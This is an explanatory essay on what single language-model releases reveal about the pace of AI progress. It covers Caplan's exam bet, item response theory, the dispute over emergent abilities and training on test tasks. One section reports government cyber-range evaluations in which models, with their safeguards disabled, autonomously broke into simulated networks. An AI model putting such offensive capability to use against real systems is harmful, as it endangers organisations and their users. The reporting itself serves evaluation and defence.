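# What a single language model release can show about the pace of AI progress

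## What would a single model release have to show about the pace of AI progress?

Developers of language models, which are AI systems that take in and produce text, release new versions every few months, each with a set of test scores. People often conclude that AI is advancing fast when a new model scores far better than the last one, and that it is slowing down when the gain is small. Whether such a conclusion holds depends on what the test measured, which earlier result the new score is compared with, and how much time passed between the two. An economics exam that two OpenAI models took in early 2023 is a useful first case, because the professor who set it published the questions, the answers, the grades and his own forecast.

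### Caplan's midterm

In late 2022, many friends of Bryan Caplan, an economics professor at George Mason University, praised ChatGPT, which OpenAI had released at the end of November. One of them, the economist Alex Tabarrok, told him that existing AI could already outperform most of their students. Caplan tested the claim with the midterm from his autumn labor economics course, for which he already had an answer key and a grading curve, and described the results in *ChatGPT Takes My Midterm and Gets a D*, a blog post of 9 January 2023. He had predicted a C−, but ChatGPT earned 31 points out of 100, a D.

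The exam has six true-or-false questions worth 10 points each (2 for the verdict and 8 for the explanation), followed by two short-answer questions worth 20 points each. Caplan gives an A for 60 points or more, a B for 45 to 59, a C for 35 to 44, a D for 25 to 34 and an F for anything lower.

Caplan took the D as a sign that enthusiasts were showing off the best output and hiding the rest. He was also skeptical because he estimates that at least 95% of new technologies fall far short of their promise (Caplan, 2023, *AI Bet!*). Matthew Barnett, who then researched AI trends at the research group Epoch AI, disagreed, and the two made a bet. By 30 January 2029, Caplan will give his six most recent midterms to an AI of Barnett's choosing, which gets one attempt at each. If it earns an A or A− on at least five of the six, Barnett wins $500; otherwise Caplan does. Barnett paid his stake in advance.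 Tabarrok, or another economist whom both accept, will settle any grading disputes and can replace an exam with an earlier one.

OpenAI released GPT-4 in mid-March. Collin Gray, a reader of Caplan's blog, ran the same midterm through it, and Caplan graded the answers. In *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*, Caplan reported a score of 73 points, which would have been the fourth-highest in the class. He had been prepared for much slower progress, with a C that year, a B in three years, and an even mix of As and Bs by 2029. Barnett also gave GPT-4 the exam, tried to imitate Caplan's strict grading, and reported a score of 66 points in *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A*.

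| Question | Maximum | ChatGPT, graded by Caplan | GPT-4, graded by Caplan | GPT-4, graded by Barnett |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackouts and labor demand | 10 | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Krugman on productivity and jobs | 10 | 2 | 10 | 7 |
| Licensing of car mechanics | 10 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Landsburg on open borders | 10 | 6 | 10 | 10 |
| Credit markets and education | 10 | 3 | 4 | 10 |
| IQ and the return to college | 10 | 3 | 8 | 10 |
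| Inflation and the minimum wage | 20 | 6 | 17 | 8 |
| Immigration and comparative advantage | 20 | 7 | 15 | 9 |
| Total | 100 | 31 | 73 | 66 |

Under Caplan's grading, the score rose on every question. The largest gain, 11 points, came on the minimum wage question, where he had called most of ChatGPT's answer nonsense. On the mechanics question, GPT-4 still did not work out that a smaller supply of mechanics, with demand no lower, must raise their wages. The totals in the two GPT-4 columns differ by 7 points, but scores on single questions differ by as much as 9, partly because the graders differed and partly because the model's answers did. On credit markets, GPT-4 answered "false" in Gray's run and "true" in Barnett's. The 7-point difference is small compared with the 42-point gain, and both totals are As.

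Caplan first suspected that GPT-4's training data included his January post, which contained the answer key, but knowledgeable friends assured him that it did not. Such contamination, where test material appears in the training data, is a general problem with these comparisons. To check, he tried an exam that could not have leaked, the midterm for a course he had never taught before. It had six questions worth 15 points each, and 50 points were enough for an A. On 3 April 2023, Caplan (2023) reported in *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A* that GPT-4 had scored 74 out of 90, the highest mark in the class. This result rules out the leaked answer key as an explanation for GPT-4's high level of performance. It is weaker evidence of how much GPT-4 improved on ChatGPT, because Caplan gave no ChatGPT score for the new exam.

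A reader of the blog raised a different doubt, that GPT-4 had benefited from questions of recall, which favor a language model because it has absorbed far more text than any student. Two of the true-or-false questions ask what a particular economist argued, Paul Krugman in one and Steven Landsburg in the other, and GPT-4 got full marks on both. When the reader replaced those two marks with GPT-4's average on the other four true-or-false questions, its total fell from 73 to 63.5, still an A, but barely. The same substitution lowers ChatGPT's score from 31 to 28, so the gain between the two models shrinks from 42 points to 35.5. Recall therefore inflated GPT-4's score more than it inflated the improvement. On the new exam, GPT-4 had almost no such advantage. It took 38 of 45 points on the three questions about what named authors had argued or found, and 36 of 45 on the other three.

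Caplan did not concede the bet. After the first A he still gave himself a 10–15% chance of winning by luck, and Barnett was not yet sure that current AI was good enough to succeed on five exams out of six. A few months later, Caplan wrote in *Explosive Growth Bet* that Barnett seemed likely to beat him. As of December 2026 the bet appears to still be open, with a little over two years to run. In April 2026, Caplan (2026) wrote in *Another End-of-the-World Bet* that AI had developed much faster since 2017 than most people expected, but he did not mention the exams.

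### Level, rate and acceleration

A *release* is a model version that its developer makes available to users on a particular date, such as ChatGPT in November 2022 or GPT-4 in March 2023. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. Most benchmarks have hundreds or thousands of questions, but Caplan's midterm served as a small one, with eight questions and one answer key. The midterm covers a *narrow task*, one well-defined kind of work taken alone. Each run was a *snapshot*, a test of one model version under one set of conditions at one time. Gray's run and Barnett's run are two snapshots of the same release.

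The word "progress" covers three different quantities. The *level* is how able models are at a given date. The *rate*, which is what people usually mean by the pace, is how fast the level rises. *Acceleration* is a rise in the rate itself. These relate to one another as position, speed and acceleration do for a car, and the number of measurements that each one needs is different. One snapshot gives a level. A rate takes two levels, measured on the same scale at known dates:

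rate = (later level − earlier level) ÷ time between them

Caplan's grades rose from 31 to 73 points in what he counted as three months, or 14 points a month. Showing acceleration takes at least three dated scores, because it means comparing one rate with another. The two labor economics grades are therefore no evidence of whether progress was speeding up. Caplan's surprise isn't evidence of that either, because he was comparing the observed rate with the rate in his forecast. Going from 31 points to a C within the year would have meant gaining 4 to 13 points in about twelve months, or roughly one point a month at the most. The observed rate was more than ten times that. This shows that his forecast was too slow, but not how fast models had been improving before he began to test them.

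The argument over the original D came from this confusion of level with rate. Caplan compared ChatGPT's 31 points with his students' results and saw a weak student. Barnett saw astonishing speed in the same score, since ten years earlier a computer could not usually have produced a coherent answer to an exam question, let alone a correct one. He quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who likened the critics to people who see a horse play chess and complain that it wins only three games in ten. Caplan replied that a D is impressive "in some sense" but that ChatGPT was not amazing by absolute standards. The exam itself provided no earlier score from which to measure the rate of progress.

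The *frontier* is the best performance that any model has reached up to a given date. When people ask how fast AI is advancing, they generally mean how fast the frontier is moving. A release moves the frontier only if it beats every earlier model. One that doesn't may still be cheaper or run faster.

### From an exam grade to the pace of AI

Concluding from Caplan's grades that AI is advancing fast requires accepting four claims: that the scores reflect ability at labor economics questions, that this ability is representative of many others, that the change between the tests is typical of a longer period, and that the trend will continue. Evidence for one of these claims gives little support to the others.

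A difference in scores reflects a difference in ability only if the test treats both models alike and the better answers come from a better grasp of the subject, rather than memorized answers, luck or a more lenient grader. Caplan's comparison meets these conditions fairly well, since the exam, scale and grader were the same both times. Caplan knew he was grading a machine, but after January he stood to lose money if the AI succeeded, so any bias probably ran against GPT-4. The comparison is weaker on the wording and format of the questions. One reader found that GPT-4 gave the right answer on mechanics' wages, with the right reasoning, once "will definitely rise" was changed to "will almost certainly rise". Another objected that the model must answer "true" or "false" before writing out any reasoning. Such quirks can keep a model from scoring as well as it could. If they lowered ChatGPT's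 score more than GPT-4's, part of the 42-point difference is an effect of the exam, and if they lowered GPT-4's score more, the real improvement was larger than the grades suggest.

In the same post, Caplan wrote that GPT-4's grade sharply raised his odds that the next version of DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator, would be able to illustrate his graphic novel. That inference assumes that whatever made one system better at economics exams is also improving systems that do something quite different. This is sometimes true, for example when developers train all their models with more computing power. But a gain on one exam may not carry over even to another exam in the same subject. On the exam that Landsburg describes in *GPT-4 Fails Economics*, GPT-4 scored 4 points out of 90 and ChatGPT scored 0.

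How much the exam result shows about AI progress also depends on which tasks a person has in mind. One reader of the bet's terms complained that passing exams has no economic use, except perhaps to students who want to cheat, and would have preferred a bet on marketing copy or film scripts. Caplan all but gave up on the exam bet but went on betting against AI in the wider economy. He expected resource shortages, slow distribution and above all regulation to hold back growth however good the technology became. In *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, a later wager on the size of the world economy in the two decades after 2024, he still expected AI to resemble electricity or the internet and take decades to have its full effect. A person can consistently accept that AI improved very fast on exams and expect it to raise economic output slowly, because no exam provides the evidence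 needed to infer one from the other.

The interval is easy to overlook, but it can change the calculated rate a great deal. Caplan spoke of three months. Barnett counted a little over two, from the January post to his own test, while the two releases were about three and a half months apart. The 42-point gain works out to roughly 20 points a month on Barnett's dates and 12 on the release dates. Much longer intervals are also possible. If a model from early 2013 would have scored close to zero, as Barnett's description of the period suggests, the average rate over the decade to GPT-4 was about 0.6 points a month.

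All of these figures are correct for the interval they describe. They differ because users get all of a model's improvement on the day it is released, though the developer may have worked on it for a year or more. An interval that begins shortly before a release and ends shortly after it contains the whole gain but only a fraction of the time that went into it, while an interval between two releases shows no progress. Estimating the long-run pace from three months assumes that those months had a typical number of releases and that those releases brought typical gains. Two test results cannot confirm either assumption, and there is some reason to doubt both here, since Caplan ran his second test because a widely anticipated model had just come out.

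The exam can support only a short forecast of continued progress. At 14 points a month, GPT-4's successors would have reached 100 in about two months, and the midterm could not have recorded any further gain, even if the models kept improving. The forecast also assumes that the causes of the recent improvement will persist. Caplan's readers argued about this under his post. One wrote that the trend mattered most, and that skeptics who kept pointing to the question AI still got wrong forgot that it had also failed the easier one six months earlier. Another answered, "Now do this for self-driving cars in 2016." This reader said those cars had gone from failing to cross open desert to handling some city traffic in about a decade, but that progress then became very slow, which surprised the companies themselves. A third replied that self-driving cars had never had public benchmarks to extrapolate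 from, whereas language models had many, along with regular relationships between the computing power used in training and the resulting performance.

The third reader's point implies that any case for expecting progress to continue rests on a record of many releases rather than one exam, using scales on which two good results do not reach the maximum score. Such records are rarer in public discussion than confident statements about speed. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* notes that papers on AI routinely open by calling progress fast, while few people give a figure. Two measures that do allow a figure appear repeatedly below. A model's *time horizon* is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that the model completes with a 50% success rate (or another stated rate). The *Epoch Capabilities Index*, or ECI, is a single scale of model ability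 that Epoch AI fits to scores on many benchmarks.

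## Why can a test score leap while ability rises steadily?

A test score depends on how hard the questions are and how the grader awards marks, as well as on the model's ability, so it can leap or stay flat while ability rises steadily. GPT-4 scored 42 points more than ChatGPT on Caplan's midterm. The same improvement in ability might have added only five points on a much harder exam, and about eight on a much easier one.

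### How ability turns into a score

Item response theory, a statistical method that test designers use for school and admissions exams, treats ability and difficulty as positions on a single scale. A standard formula gives the chance that a test taker succeeds at a task:

P(success) = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−x))

The symbol θ (theta) is *latent ability*, which statisticians infer from scores rather than observe directly. The task's difficulty is b, and the function σ converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. When ability equals difficulty, θ − b is zero and the chance of success is 50%. The task's *discrimination*, a, sets how sharply the chance of success rises as ability passes the difficulty.

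The same formula can be written in terms of *log-odds*, the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure:

ln(P ÷ (1 − P)) = a(θ − b)

On any one task, then, each extra unit of ability adds the same amount to the log-odds of success, but not the same number of percentage points. Caplan's grades illustrate this if we treat the share of marks as a chance of success. ChatGPT's 31% corresponds to log-odds of −0.8 and GPT-4's 73% to +1.0. That gain of 1.8 multiplies the odds of success by six. The same gain takes a model from 1% to 5.7%, or from 90% to 98.2%. This calculation doesn't settle whether equal steps in log-odds are equal amounts of ability in any deeper sense.

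A test's discrimination matters as much as the starting point. Suppose that a developer makes seven releases at equal intervals, that each is one unit more able than the last, and that the fourth release's ability equals the test's difficulty.

| Ability minus difficulty (θ − b) | Score if a = 1 | Score if a = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | 5% | 0% |
| −2 | 12% | 0% |
| −1 | 27% | 2% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
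| 1 | 73% | 98% |
| 2 | 88% | 100% |
| 3 | 95% | 100% |

On the test with high discrimination, the score barely changes over the first three releases, rises from 2% to 98% over the next two, and barely changes over the last two. A plot of these scores would make progress appear to speed up and then stop, although ability rose at a constant rate throughout.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) applies the same formula to scores on whole benchmarks, which is the approach behind the ECI. Here, the slope reflects how widely a benchmark's tasks vary in difficulty. If the tasks are all about equally hard, a model that learns to do one can soon do the rest, and the score rises quickly. If the tasks range from easy to hard, the score rises more gradually. The same model is therefore more likely to show a leap on a narrow task than on a broad benchmark.

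The flat ends of the curve hide progress. Ho and colleagues point out that OpenAI's first GPT model and GPT-2 would both score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, although GPT-2 is substantially more capable. At the other end, OpenAI's later models o1 and o3 would probably both score nearly perfectly on WinoGrande, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to. The floor isn't always zero, since guessing earns about 25% on questions with four options, and errors in an answer key can keep the ceiling below 100%. A benchmark whose best scores are near the ceiling has reached *saturation* and no longer separates the leading models. The floor also makes forecasting harder, because it's difficult to tell how hard a benchmark is while every model scores near zero. Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks for this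 reason.

### Tasks with many steps

A task that requires many correct steps in a row often behaves like a test with high discrimination. If a model completes each step with probability p, the steps are independent, and a single failure ruins the whole attempt, its chance of completing L steps is p multiplied by itself L times:

P(whole task) = p^L

A model that gets each step right 90% of the time finishes a 20-step task 12% of the time. Raising its reliability to 98% per step lifts that to 67%. On a 100-step task, the same improvement takes the success rate from practically zero to 13%. Someone who checked only whether tasks were finished would report a sudden new ability, when the error rate per step had fallen from 10% to 2%.

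These assumptions are crude, because real tasks have both hard and easy steps, and a model that notices its mistakes can fix them. Getting better at fixing mistakes can itself make a score leap. If a model still gets 90% of steps right on the first try but learns to repair half of its errors, it ends up with 95% of steps right, and its success rate on the 20-step task triples from 12% to 36%.

Partial credit reduces these effects. Caplan gave it, so ChatGPT scored 31 points without answering any question perfectly. If he had given points only for perfect answers, ChatGPT would have scored 0, and GPT-4, which earned full marks on two of the 10-point questions, would have scored 20. The gain would have been smaller in points, but it would have looked like a new ability.

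### The dispute over emergent abilities

Researchers have argued since 2022 about whether this arithmetic explains the most striking leaps in language model scores. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) lists dozens of tasks on which small models did no better than chance and larger ones did much better. It calls an ability *emergent* if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. It measures size mainly by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model.

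On a set of addition, subtraction and multiplication problems, GPT-3 models scored close to zero across several orders of magnitude of training compute, then their scores rose sharply at about 2 × 10²² operations. Scores for Google's LaMDA models did the same at about 10²³. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, models trained with about 10²² operations or fewer scored no better than chance, while those trained with 3 to 5 × 10²³ scored far better. Word in Context tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 scored no better than chance on it at any size, and its developers suggested that its architecture or training objective might be the cause. Google's PaLM later scored above chance without the architectural changes they had proposed, using roughly eight times as much compute as the largest GPT-3. GPT-3's scores had stayed flat because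 the test could not register ability below a certain level.

Wei and colleagues already suspected that scoring contributed to the leaps. On six of the emergent tasks, they found that the probability models assigned to the correct answer improved even among small models whose scores were close to random. They judged scoring an incomplete explanation, because leaps also appeared on classification tasks, which have no long answer in which small errors could compound.

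Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), turned the suspicion into a theory with testable predictions. They assumed that p, a model's chance of getting each token right, rises smoothly with the model's size. (A token is a short piece of text, such as a digit or part of a word.) If the grader accepts an answer only when all L tokens are correct, the score is roughly p^L, which stays near zero and then rises sharply. Multiple-choice grading has a similar effect. A model gets full credit if it gives the right option the highest probability and none otherwise, so a small shift in probability that moves the right option from second place to first changes the score from 0 to 1.

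They tested the theory in three settings. The first was arithmetic with the GPT-3 family. Performance on the longer answers jumped when they graded each answer as right or wrong, but improved smoothly when they graded the same answers by the number of tokens that needed correcting. They also generated more test questions, because a short test cannot distinguish a success rate of one in a thousand from zero. On the longer test, even the smallest models scored above chance.

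"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" examined the claimed emergent abilities in BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks, and found that more than 92% of them appeared under two scoring rules, exact match and multiple choice. On tasks where LaMDA had shown a leap under multiple-choice grading, the leap vanished under the Brier score, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the correct answer. The paper also created leaps on purpose in image models, where nobody had reported any. Networks that classify handwritten characters improved gradually when graded one image at a time, but suddenly when they had to classify several images correctly to get any credit.

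These experiments show that scoring can create a leap and that it did create some well-known ones. They do not show that every leap has this cause, and Schaeffer and colleagues allow that some abilities may really appear abruptly. They also mention that progress can look sudden simply because there are too few large models to compare. They could query four sizes of GPT-3, and the largest was 26 times the size of the next largest. Releases have the same problem, since outsiders don't see the models that would have come between one release and the next.

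*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) includes an example from Ganguli and colleagues that shows how much the spacing between model sizes matters. On three-digit addition, a model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) was right 1% of the time, one with 13 billion 8% of the time, and one with 175 billion 80% of the time. The second gain is ten times as large in percentage points, but it took nearly four doublings in size, while the first took little more than one. In log-odds, the gain per doubling fell from about 1.9 to 1.0, so by that measure improvement slowed during the supposed leap.

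Berti and colleagues nonetheless find the case against emergence weaker than it looks. They argue that counting wrong tokens is a strange way to grade arithmetic, because an answer of 2724 instead of 9724 has only one wrong digit but is off by 7,000. They also observe that some of the smooth curves are drawn on a logarithmic axis, where a rise from 10% to nearly 100% looks small. Wei and colleagues had found a few tasks, including modular arithmetic and the names of chemical elements, where performance jumped even with partial credit.

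Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) gave a more systematic reply in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They compared models by *pretraining loss*, a measure of how badly a model predicts text during initial training. They trained more than 30 models of different sizes from scratch on the same body of text and tested them on 12 datasets. Models with the same loss did about equally well, whatever their size. On eight datasets, performance improved from the start as loss fell. On the other four, which contained exam questions and mathematics word problems, it stayed at the level of guessing until loss fell to about 2.2, then began to rise. For the exam questions, the threshold remained when they replaced right-or-wrong grading with the probability given to the correct option. It was less clear with the Brier score, a measure of error in the predicted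 probabilities, which fell somewhat before the threshold too, though Du and colleagues argue that such a fall doesn't always mean better performance on the task.

Berti and colleagues describe the improvement as abrupt, but Du and colleagues write that performance "gradually climbs" once loss is below 2.2. A forecast that extends the flat part of the line past this threshold would still be wrong, though the finding gives no reason to think that ability jumps there.

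Several studies from 2025 and 2026 found sharp changes that do not depend on the scoring rule, mostly in small models that researchers could train many times. *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) supports the idea of a loss threshold, because all but the smallest of its models acquired particular recall abilities at nearly the same loss, regardless of size. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) accepts the criticism of right-or-wrong scoring but still finds discontinuous behavior using continuous measures. Gu and colleagues (2025), summarized in a survey by Berti and colleagues, trained models on web text mixed with a small set of invented biographies. Below a certain proportion of biographies, the models memorized almost none of the facts, even after seeing each one thousands of times. Elhady and colleagues (2025), also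 covered in that survey, found two models that predicted text equally well but differed greatly in what they could do, so loss does not fully predict ability.

Of these studies, the one by Zhao and colleagues (2026) bears most directly on single releases. According to Berti and colleagues, Zhao's team trained 200 to 250 small models at each size that differed only in the random numbers used in training. Near the size at which an ability appeared, the runs fell into two clusters, one that mostly failed and one that mostly succeeded. The chance of landing in the successful cluster rose smoothly with size. A developer that trains one model per size could therefore see a leap, or miss one, by luck. The pattern also held with continuous scoring when Zhao's team further trained two somewhat larger existing models. It is unclear how far it extends to frontier models, which are much larger and which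 developers can't afford to train 200 times.

Sun and Wang (2025) looked at thousands of publicly available models instead of a few famous ones, and found no sharp jump on any of 12 benchmarks, according to the same survey. This is compatible with the clusters, because averaging over many models smooths individual leaps into a gradual slope. The overview *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still treats the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested. When a new release leaps from near zero to a high score, the cause could be steady improvement, a real discontinuity or a mixture of the two, and the two scores alone are not enough to tell which.

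### From no successes to nothing but successes

A current example comes from the AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests advanced models. Its report *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, describes how three OpenAI models did on its hardest cyber range, a simulated company network that a model must break into without human help. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The newer GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). An unrelated infrastructure problem had stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run, according to *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (EconoTimes, 2026). The institute had spent five months building the network, and its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said it had expected the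 test to remain unbeaten for much longer.

The test conditions favored the models in some ways. The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. But the test was harder than the institute's earlier ones in one way, because the builders had not deliberately left a way into the network.

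A change from no successes to all successes shows a large improvement but not its size. The log-odds of 0% and 100% are infinite, so the formula gives no figure for the gain. A model with a true success rate of 10% would fail 12 times in a row in more than a quarter of cases, and one with a true rate of 90% would succeed 11 times in a row in nearly a third. The results would therefore fit a rise from 10% to 90%, a gain of 4.4 in log-odds, or a far bigger one equally well.

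Tests with intermediate scores give a better idea of the size. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, from a company that tests the security of AI models, compares the same two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, on other hacking challenges:

| Challenges | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber, easy | 14% | 63% | 2.3 |
| FrontierCyber, medium | 15% | 30% | 0.9 |
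| FrontierCyber, hard | 17% | 39% | 1.1 |
| FrontierCyber, elite | 0% | 0% | unknown |
| CyScenarioBench | 27% | 59% | 1.4 |

These are substantial gains for one release, but the model did not go from complete failure to complete success on any of the tests. Someone who saw only the elite challenge results would have concluded that nothing had changed. The difficulty labels are imperfect, since GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on the hard challenges than on the easy ones.

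On The Last Ones, an earlier network built by the AI Security Institute, the same set of runs showed both a leap and a moderate gain. The test simulates a 32-step attack that the institute estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours, and it records how many steps each model completes. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish all 32, in 3 of its 10 attempts. But its average was only 22 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, according to Blockport's *Claude Mythos completes simulated attack, solves 73% of CTFs*. Those figures imply that Mythos Preview averaged about 18 steps in the seven runs it did not finish, only about two more than Opus 4.6's average, so much of the gain came from the three complete runs.

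They also show a limit of the p^L formula. If all 32 steps had been equally hard and any failure had ended the run, a model averaging 16 steps would have finished more than a fifth of the time. Opus 4.6 never finished, which suggests that some of the later steps were much harder than the earlier ones. A model that gets past a hard step may go on to complete several more, so the average also jumps, though less than the completion rate.

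Once a model finishes every run, its completion rate can't rise any further, but other measures can still improve. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both completed every run on the newer network, so their completion rates show no progress between the two releases. But Constantin reports that the median successful run took 42.6 hours and cost $429 with GPT-6 Astra, and took 15.4 hours and cost $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra.

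### What a crossed threshold is worth

A leap in a test score can matter even if the underlying ability rose smoothly. People often need a whole task done, and half of a working program or a tax return that is 90% correct may be worth little. A scoring rule that exaggerates the change in a model's ability can therefore still accurately measure the change in its usefulness. Schaeffer and colleagues concede that the best way to score a model depends on what people want from it, and that they know of no research on whether human judgment has thresholds.

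The threshold depends on the consequences of failure and how easily someone can recognize success, so the same steady rise in ability crosses one user's threshold years before another's. If failed attempts matter little and success is obvious, the model that completes a 20-step task 12% of the time has a 73% chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries, which makes it useful before its score looks impressive. If each failure does serious harm and the user needs 99% reliability on the whole task, the model must get each step right 99.95% of the time, and even the improved model, with its 67% success rate, is far from adequate.

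Hacking resembles the first case, because an attacker can often try again and needs to succeed only once. That is a reason to take the network result seriously whether or not the models' ability jumped, and Constantin reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organizations to reassess their resilience at once. How much danger the result implies for real companies depends on conditions the test left out. Active defenders could make repeated attempts much harder, and a publicly available version of the model with working safeguards might refuse to take part.

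When a model crosses a threshold, the main evidence about the pace of progress is the date. Models first completed The Last Ones in April 2026 and the harder network by mid-November, about seven months later. We could calculate a rate from those dates if we knew how much more ability the second network requires. Estimating that difference requires models that succeed on each network some of the time, but every model so far has either always failed or always succeeded on the second.

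## Can a gain come from training aimed at the task?

A model can score far higher than its predecessor because its developer prepared it for that kind of test, even if it improved little at anything else. One way to represent this is to add a term to the formula for success on a task:

ln(P ÷ (1 − P)) = a(θ + t − b)

As before, θ is general ability and b is the task's difficulty. The new term, t, is the benefit of preparing for this particular task. The score depends only on the sum of θ and t, so an increase in t raises it exactly as much as an equal increase in θ. Only the increase in θ would also raise the model's scores on other tasks.

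Preparation can come from leaked test questions, from practice on similar tasks, or from reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check.

### How preparation raises a score

A model can answer leaked questions from memory. Suppose a share c of the questions leaked, the model remembers all their answers, and it would otherwise get a proportion P right. Its score is then c + (1 − c)P. If 20% of the questions leaked and P is 50%, the model scores 60%. It would still score only 50% on new questions, so none of the gain carries over.

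Training on similar tasks teaches a model the format of a test and the steps its questions usually require. A developer might, for example, add thousands of multiple-choice questions from other exams to the training data. The gain should carry over to new questions of the same type, but perhaps not to the same subject matter in another format. Developers can also aim at a benchmark without copying any of it. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a method that ranks web documents by their similarity to benchmark examples and favors the closest ones in training. Even the top-ranked documents were just moderately similar to the examples.

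In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems, a program checks the answers, and training makes the successful approaches more likely. This suits mathematics and programming, where most of the measured acceleration in AI has occurred. The gain should carry over to new problems in the same field, but transfer to other fields is less reliable. In *Breaking Barriers* (2025), models trained this way on mathematics, code or both improved by an average of 11.08% on mathematics and 5.82% on code, but lost 0.27% on tasks that depend mainly on knowledge. Even transfer between mathematics and code is uncertain. Mathematics training improved coding in *Breaking Barriers*, but often made it worse in *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025).

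Some evidence suggests that reinforcement learning mostly makes existing abilities more reliable. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) gave models many attempts at each problem and checked whether any succeeded. It concluded that the base model, the version before this training, limits what reinforcement learning can achieve. Distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's written solutions, went beyond that limit. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) found that steering a base model on about 5–12% of its tokens closed most of the gap with a version trained by reinforcement learning.

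A model that once needed a hundred attempts at a task and now succeeds on the first is much more useful, whether or not the ability is new. But if training mainly makes existing abilities more reliable, gains may slow as fewer unreliable abilities are left to improve. These experiments used fairly small open models, so they do not show that frontier models have the same limit.

### Equal practice for older and newer models

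Developers rarely publish their training data, so outsiders cannot subtract the effect of a model's earlier training on the test task from its score. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, addressed this problem by training every model further on the task. If such training has diminishing returns, enough of it will raise every model's score by about the same total amount, and any remaining difference in scores must have another cause.

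They tested 56 base models, with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters, and divided them by whether their training took place before or after November 2023. Around that time, developers' technical reports began to mention practices such as adding question-and-answer data to initial training. To compare the two groups at equal training compute, the researchers fitted this equation:

accuracy = r + α × max(0, log C − c) + dN

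Here r is the score from guessing, C is training compute, c is the point at which scores start to rise above guessing, and α is how steeply they rise from there. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so d is the newer models' lead. That lead was 7.3 percentage points on the MMLU exam and 19.1 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The researchers then trained every model on about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks, or on about 600,000 mathematics problems. When they retested the models, the lead had shrunk to half a point on each test.

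The researchers tested the explanation by trying to create the same gap on purpose. They gave practice only to older models, which then beat unpracticed copies of themselves by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K. They also changed the question format of ARC and HellaSwag, which test school science and common sense. These tests are normally scored by which answer the model rates as the most probable continuation of the question, without listing the options together as MMLU does.

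| Test | Gap between newer and older models (points) | Gap after equal practice (points) |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, options listed | 7.3 | 0.5 |
| MMLU, options not listed | 0.8 | – |
| ARC, options not listed | 0.1 | – |
| ARC, options listed | 12.0 | 1.4 |
| HellaSwag, options not listed | 1.2 | – |
| HellaSwag, options listed | 11.4 | 0.9 |
| GSM8K | 19.1 | 0.5 |

On the three multiple-choice tests, a large gap between older and newer models appeared only when the models had to choose an answer from a list. The newer models had apparently become better at answering multiple-choice questions without knowing more about the subjects. Memorized answers are an unlikely explanation because they should have helped in both formats.

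Practice also let the leap in MMLU scores occur with less training compute. Without it, older models needed about 1.3 × 10²² operations to beat guessing. After 64,000 practice examples, they needed about 5.6 × 10²⁰, or 23 times less. Part of the supposed emergence on this exam therefore came from familiarity with its format.

The comparison holds training compute constant, so it shows only that developers had become little better at turning a given amount of compute into ability on these tests. Models trained with more compute still scored higher after equal practice, so bigger training runs still brought progress. The result also leaves room for some real improvement at equal compute. In a further analysis of GSM8K, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues estimated the remaining difference at zero with a standard error of 3.2 points, which would fit a true gain of up to about six points. Some newer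 models also needed less compute to run. Llama 3 8B closely matched Llama 2 70B, which took similar compute to train but has almost nine times as many parameters.

Later work supports the method but also shows how hard it is to give models equal practice. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) found that one model's accuracy on the MATH-500 benchmark varied by more than 16% depending on which dataset it practiced on. They therefore let models practice on the benchmark's own questions. Each model first trained on a single problem with its answer, then on the remaining questions without answers, treating its own most common answer as correct. Before this practice, versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B with extra reasoning training beat the base model by an average of 27 points. Afterwards the lead almost disappeared, although distilled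 models kept an advantage.

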